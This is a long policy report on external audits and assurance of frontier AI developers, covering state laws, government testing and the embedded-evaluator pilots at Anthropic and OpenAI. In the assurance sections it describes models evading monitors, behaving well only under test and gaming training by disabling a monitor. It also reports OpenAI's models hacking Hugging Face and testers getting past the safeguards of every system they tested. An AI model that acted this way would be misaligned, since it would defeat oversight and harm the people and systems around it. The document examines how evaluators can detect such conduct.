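On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred million billion billion) and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The imaginary bank buys its model, so the act doesn't apply to it. A start-up that trains an equally large model but has revenue of $400 million is also exempt from the audit, though it must still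 report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

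The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Every year the developer must hire an independent auditor to report whether it has "substantially complied" with this part of the act. The auditor describes any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommended improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff with enough power in charge of them. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who did the audit, their methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

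Under the enacted text, the audit covers only Section 10, which deals with the framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks and false statements. Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, but the deadlines for reporting incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer that reported an incident to the state too late could therefore still get a clean audit report, unless the delay also violated its framework.

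The developer also writes most of the criteria. The act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no maximum level of risk. One developer might promise to hold back any model that gives a novice useful help with a dangerous virus, while another might hold back only a model that could guide the novice through every step. Both could pass the audit, although the second accepts far more risk. The act doesn't require the auditor to test either model. It also doesn't define "substantially", so auditors may disagree about whether one skipped test out of forty matters.

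Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, this phrase refers to an established body of rules, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about what the key risks are. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the voluntary framework that NIST published in 2023 the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. That overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, but neither document establishes when a model is too dangerous to release. (The same article describes steps in California and Virginia towards registering or licensing auditors.)

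The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. The act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a safety test might have to negotiate for access to the model.

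Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore not see the evidence that would justify a lawsuit.

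The first reports could take some time to appear because the act sets a deadline for publishing an audit report but not for finishing the audit. An auditor hired in January 2028 would also have no earlier year under the Illinois rules to examine, though most developers will already have records from following California's similar law. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the audit duty begins.

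Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur a penalty for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework. A critical audit report could give the attorney general a list of violations to pursue, though the report is not itself a violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $3 million penalty would be 0.03% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million over its general-purpose models. Bad publicity may therefore worry developers more than the penalty.

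### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, doesn't require an audit. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's research database, *California SB 53* (2025). For each new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

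An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Lawmakers then removed the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the final law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationally, but it described the law accurately.

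New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from their bill, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements. The office could use this power to demand more information, but the act does not mention audits. (Levi and colleagues give New York's thresholds from an older version. The final ones match those in Illinois.)

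| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| Must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the incident report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
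| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to be audited, though the draft Great American AI Act contains provisions on independent verification.

Illinois has already said it would accept federal rules in place of its own only if they address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, are at least as strict about reporting incidents, and require independent audits at least equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that made verification optional wouldn't qualify, and the voluntary White House accord probably wouldn't either. Congress could also override state laws altogether, in which case frontier developers would have to undergo audits only if the federal law required them.

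### Federal testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It has no power of its own to demand access to a model or stop its release, but its tests can find faults that a review of records would miss. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take control of the computer sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

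President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up another channel for testing. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

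An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration abandoned it after the industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Defense One describes them only as access before public release.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it requires the departments to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. The order also covers much less than a developer's own safety framework should. For example, a model could give dangerous help with a biological virus without having the cyber abilities that would make it a covered model. There is good reason to classify cyber tests, because a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. But outsiders can't rely on a result if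 they haven't seen it and don't know the criteria used. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives buyers no right to them.

The administration has also kept the voluntary framework secret. It reportedly completed it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

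### Export controls and the dispute over licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A company that can't reliably tell which users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone to obey such a ban. Conner reports that the models returned on 1 July.

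Before they did, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence company, reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want the process to become "the long-term default". Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treats the OpenAI case as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

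The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice, and that the treatment of both companies confirmed this. The Center for American Progress, which is usually on the other side politically, agrees that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. They reason that a developer can hardly refuse a voluntary test if the government can take its model off the market afterwards.

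The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section but doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls, so it is weaker than the ban on such requirements that Defense One describes. An article in Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. But a developer would have to sue first, and one with a model ready to sell may prefer to cooperate.

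In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each needed the government's consent to sell a model freely, so "licensing" is a fair description. But a proper licensing system would have published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release. Transformer doesn't object to the power itself, and notes that Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. RANE objects that delays could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

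Buyers gain little assurance from any of this. When the government allows a model back on the market without publishing its decision, the bank can't tell whether the government found the model safe, accepted a new safeguard or changed its mind about the law.

### British government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry DSIT, also tests frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Like CAISI, it needs developers' consent to access models before release and can't block a model.

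The institute publishes some general results. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. They needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. These results show that the safeguards had improved but that a determined expert could still defeat them. A developer's records alone would be unlikely to establish either point so clearly.

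The unpublished American framework could also affect Britain. If it restricts sharing with foreign governments, as Conner suggests it might, British testers could lose early access to American models even if their developers want to provide it.

### What bank and medical regulators examine

Many companies that use AI already have a regulator that examines them, though most will never deal with a government testing laboratory. If the imaginary bank were American, federal examiners could read its records, interview its staff and order it to fix problems. They could ask who approved the website assistant, how the bank chose its limit on wrong answers, what customers complain about and whether the vendor gives notice before it changes the model. The Bank Service Company Act also lets them examine services that outside firms perform for banks. They would normally review the bank's own tests of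 the assistant rather than put thousands of questions to it themselves.

American regulators' guidance is less specific for the assistant than for the bank's older models. In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on developing, independently testing and monitoring models. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional loan-scoring model but not an assistant built on a large language model.

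The assistant is still subject to supervision, because the bank must operate safely, manage its vendors and obey consumer law whatever technology it uses. But examiners have no shared description of how much testing is enough for a system that can answer the same question in different ways, so two banks could get different advice. Customers are unlikely to find out, because American bank examination reports are confidential.

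To decide whether software is a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks first at what the manufacturer intends it to do. A language model that drafts appointment letters is not a medical device, but one that interprets a scan and suggests a diagnosis usually is. Software that advises doctors can be exempt if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A language model's explanation may not meet that condition, because it can sound convincing without giving the real basis for the answer.

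If a device needs FDA review before sale, the manufacturer submits a description of the product and evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA mostly assesses this evidence and doesn't repeat the tests, though it can ask for more evidence and inspect the manufacturer. Since 2022 it has also been able to approve a plan for future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application. If the product is built on a vendor's language model, the manufacturer would also need the vendor to keep the old model running until its replacement had passed the tests in the plan, which the vendor may not want to do.

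### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has no general AI law. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own areas. It did not make the principles legally binding, so regulators can enforce them only through the laws they already administer.

A British bank's AI assistant would come under several regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) could examine whether the assistant gives customers information they can understand and whether the bank prevents foreseeable harm. The Information Commissioner's Office could examine how the assistant uses personal data, and can carry out compulsory audits. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the bank's financial soundness. Its principles on model risk took effect in 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and their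 definition of a model includes those whose output is not a number. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software.

The FCA and the PRA can also require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The regulator imposes this audit duty on a particular company, usually because it has a concern about that company. It sets the scope, and can reject the bank's choice of expert or appoint one itself. In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, and the state has no say unless the choice breaks the act's rules. But every large developer in Illinois will need an audit, while a British bank may never have to commission a report if nobody notices its problems.

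These regulators have much more power over the bank than over its model vendor. If the bank's assistant misleads customers because of a fault in the vendor's model, the FCA can make the bank fix or withdraw the assistant, but it has no general authority over how the vendor trains models. The Treasury can bring a supplier under direct financial supervision if the supplier's failure would threaten the financial system's stability, but that would be hard to show for most AI vendors. The AI Security Institute may know more about the model than the regulators do, but can't order the vendor to change it.

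### Punishing false statements

California, New York and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

A state can enforce such a rule without inspecting every developer, but somebody has to discover the false statement. Suppose a developer says it finished its cybersecurity tests before releasing a model, but it finished them two weeks after the release. In Illinois, an auditor who compares the test records with the release date should notice. In California or New York, the attorney general may never hear about it unless an employee comes forward, so whistleblower protections matter more in those states.

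For ordinary AI products, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

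The Workado case was fairly easy to prove because the company had advertised a number that others could check. Publication duties like those in the three state laws help by making developers describe specific tests and thresholds, but a cautious lawyer can still keep those descriptions vague.

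## Access and publication in audits of frontier developers

The Illinois law does not specify whether auditors can get access to the model itself. This matters because an assessor needs more than conversations with a model to tell how the company trained it, and more than the company's policies to tell how it behaves. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, contracts with frontier developers mostly determine what outside assessors may see and how much they may publish.

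### What each kind of access permits

Suppose a developer claims that its new model never tries to evade the software that monitors it. The simplest way for an assessor to check is to send requests through the public interface and read the replies, as any customer can. The assessor can set tasks that the model would finish faster by evading the monitor. One clear evasion would disprove the claim, but even if the assessor finds none in a thousand replies, the model may still evade the monitor in a situation the assessor didn't think to test.

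METR faced a similar constraint in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before Anthropic released it. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR couldn't establish that bound. With a little extra information from Anthropic, it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

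*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than "black-box" access, in which they see only what goes into a model and what comes out. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it up, and the calculations it performs as it answers. They can then search systematically for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing, and retrain a copy of the model to find out whether a dangerous ability lies behind its refusals. The paper also asked for "outside-the-box" information, such as training data and the developer's own test results. To prevent leaks, it suggested restricted interfaces, work on the company's premises and legal duties of confidentiality.

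An assessor with access to the model's internals could train a copy of the model to evade the monitor and measure how often it succeeds. That would show how much damage the model could do if it tried, which is a stronger finding than that it didn't try during a test. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, gives another reason for such access: a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during it. But researchers can't yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internals, so the original claim would still be only probable.

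Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw version from customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. An assessor might find a plan to evade monitoring there, although a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour.

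Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. They include the training data, the scores the model received and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the model once got a higher score by switching off a slow monitor, the assessor might find in the records that training had rewarded behaviour the developer denies. Checkpoints also let the assessor test earlier versions, which the company may have used internally for months before it released anything.

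None of this evidence shows how staff handle the model. An engineer might mention in an interview that one team runs it without the monitor, which nobody had written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The assessor still has to check the engineer's account, for example against the monitor's logs.

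When auditors find a troubling practice, governance records such as board minutes and release approvals can show whether anyone with the power to stop it knew about it. Records of how the company allocates computing power are also useful, because a large amount of computing that no listed project explains might be an undisclosed training run.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. Unlike the two assurance levels accountants use, AALs depend heavily on how much access the auditor has.

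At AAL-1, the auditor relies a good deal on what the company provides and draws conclusions mainly about one system. For the claim about the monitor, the auditor might test the model and the monitor but assume that the company has correctly described where the monitor runs. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best practice of the time, when most outside assessments used only public information and products. They recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

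At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The auditor might review internal records and interview engineers to learn where the monitor runs and whether staff act on its alarms. But the auditor would still have to assume that nobody had faked the records or hidden a copy of the model. Brundage and colleagues set this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

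AAL-3 removes more of these assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that is serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet. This may be because ruling out a hidden copy, as in the monitor example, would require the auditor to account for everything running on the company's computers without relying on the company's own list. The company would be reluctant to let an outsider see all of it, since a leak could give away its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summaries. They call for research on such tools and for trial audits at the leading companies.

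Even a high level of assurance doesn't last. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a conclusion about the monitor would lapse when the company connected the model to a new tool that the monitor didn't cover.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors work inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff, so they could in principle go beyond AAL-1. Anthropic and OpenAI took up the idea after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. In September, Dario Amodei pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the company's finished models and how it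 trains them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had gained access to the company. Anthropic wants outside experts to see the safety evidence that it considers too sensitive to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding.

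OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors.
- METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
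- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to find deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and correct training.

The table compares the terms. A dash means unconfirmed, not absent.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
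|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | Number –; OpenAI must approve each person | Interpretability researchers; number – |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Scope | Risk assessments, so far including the speed of AI research | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | One training run; a later test of monitoring is provisional | Selected internal tests and a handful of models | Monitoring and debugging of training |
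| Payment | METR accepts none | – | METR accepts none | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | – |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
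| Delay | No veto; terms for delay – | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Disputes | – | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI's common protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee | OpenAI's common protocol |

METR takes no compensation, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give it access to models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research. METR would lose some of this support if a developer stopped cooperating, though it would lose less than a firm that depended on the developer's fees.

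Goodfire's pilot is closer to consulting than to external assurance. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. But if a consultant reports a fault to the team that trains the model, and the team fixes it, outsiders still have no independent conclusion to rely on.

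### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, but the pilots give much less. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

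Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This rule might deter an engineer from raising a concern about a missed warning.

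Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, an approved engineer might say that the monitor was off for a week in October. If the logs show the gap, Apollo Research can report it. If the logs are incomplete and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. This rule stops an assessor from publishing gossip as fact, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

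The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction on Transluce. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its testers, it can't publish that finding. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings and could press OpenAI to act, so the work may improve safety even if the public learns nothing from it.

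OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A short first trial is a sensible way to find security problems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and left out the September pledge. The pilots plausibly do fulfil the accord, which requires only an independent external auditor or evaluator.

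The assessors have at least kept the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work as essential. Readers may need that explanation, because OpenAI has narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo Research, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December. Apollo Research may therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such actions. If so, it should issue a disclaimer, as an accountant does when there isn't enough evidence for an opinion.

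### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) sets out both accounts.

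Bot Mutiny's account doesn't name the organisation, so it doesn't support claims that METR received the information. The reason for the dismissals is also unsettled. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack. That made the timing look bad for the company. But AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies firing them for warning about dangers. An employer can also have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what permission they had.

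The case affects external assurance whichever side is right. Safety researchers often need to discuss unpublished work with outside evaluators, and cautious researchers will say less if they can't tell what they are allowed to discuss. A developer could reduce this problem by giving its staff a written list of subjects they may discuss with an assessor and naming someone to answer questions about anything else.

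### METR's reports on Anthropic

Deep access has produced its most detailed public results so far at Anthropic. On 5 November METR published two reports on whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters because if a developer's models do much of the work of building better models, the developer could advance faster than its safety staff or any regulator can follow.

METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. It also read a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

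*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought an improvement that once took Anthropic a year would now take about six months. This doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions, and a model can improve quickly at these while still choosing badly among vague goals.

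The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checked the company's own conclusions. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

METR and Anthropic also differed over what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have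 been more informative than "less than two".

METR has the better argument. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, almost certainly much smaller than the error in an estimate of this kind. The public sentence may have been literally true, and a prosecutor would struggle to call it a false statement under laws like California's. But it gave readers a firm upper limit on a question that the company's own staff considered open. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the discrepancy, which is a strong argument for giving assessors access to internal documents.

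In May, METR (2026) had also published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, finding its case on automated research inadequate as written. METR then published an updated review based on planned changes to the text, which it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. Outside review can therefore change what a developer publishes, though a better argument in a report doesn't by itself make a model safer.

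### What a reader can still rely on

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

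Readers can be fairly confident that the report reflects METR's actual conclusions, since Anthropic couldn't veto it and METR published findings that the company might have preferred to leave out. They can also rely on its list of gaps more than on an ordinary redacted document, in which nobody explains whether the redactions cover a detail or the main point. An investor can therefore treat "about twice as fast" as a well-informed outsider's honest estimate.

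Readers can't check whether the estimate follows from the evidence. This matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Suppose one hidden chart implies a factor of 1.5 and another a factor of 3. METR might sensibly settle on about 2, while another expert might trust the second chart and be far more worried. Without the charts, a reader can't judge which reading is better supported or tell how close the decision was.

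A reader also cannot establish whether METR saw everything relevant. The company supplied the data, and METR's staff could ask about gaps only if they noticed them. The depth of access looks like a step towards AAL-2, but the assessment covered only one question, and AAL-2 requires examining the whole company.

METR had far fewer problems with redaction in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information from the four companies was important to that report's conclusions. The report concerned the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, while the November assessment concerned the speed of research, which would probably interest rivals more. Assessors with deeper access may therefore have to leave more of their argument out of what they publish, because they see more secrets.

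Redaction is normal in other kinds of assurance. Shareholders never see the files behind a financial audit, but they can rely partly on detailed auditing standards and on a regulator that inspects auditors' files. Frontier AI has no such regulator yet. A developer could let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees, or send the full report to a public body, which Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases. METR and the developer could also publish ranges in place of exact figures. For example, stating that three indicators fell between 1.5 and 2.5 would help readers considerably without helping rivals much.

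### The argument over working inside the company

Critics of embedding argue that assessors who share an office with a developer's staff come to share the staff's outlook. Assessors who get to know the staff and see how hard they work may start to give them the benefit of the doubt. American bank regulators move resident examiners to other banks every few years partly for this reason.

Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. He also considers METR too small for the task, and objects to Amodei's comparison with bank examiners because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't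 do to its examiners.

The hardest objection to answer is that an assessor who knows a harsh report could end the arrangement has a reason to soften it, even with no money involved. METR's disagreements with Anthropic over the threshold and the factor of two are some evidence that it hasn't softened its reports. But the evidence is limited, because METR agreed with the company on the more important question of whether the risk was low, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react if METR disagreed about that.

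Defenders of embedding reply that assessors who stay outside see a model too late. Until recently, these assessors often got only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm, and testing the finished model reveals almost nothing about these.

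Apollo Research sells this kind of work and would benefit if developers accepted the argument, but the argument is sound. It shows that somebody independent needs to be inside the company early, but not that people can work there for months and stay independent, so it doesn't answer Gyges's objection. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests give colleagues outside the company some way to notice when an embedded assessor has become too lenient.

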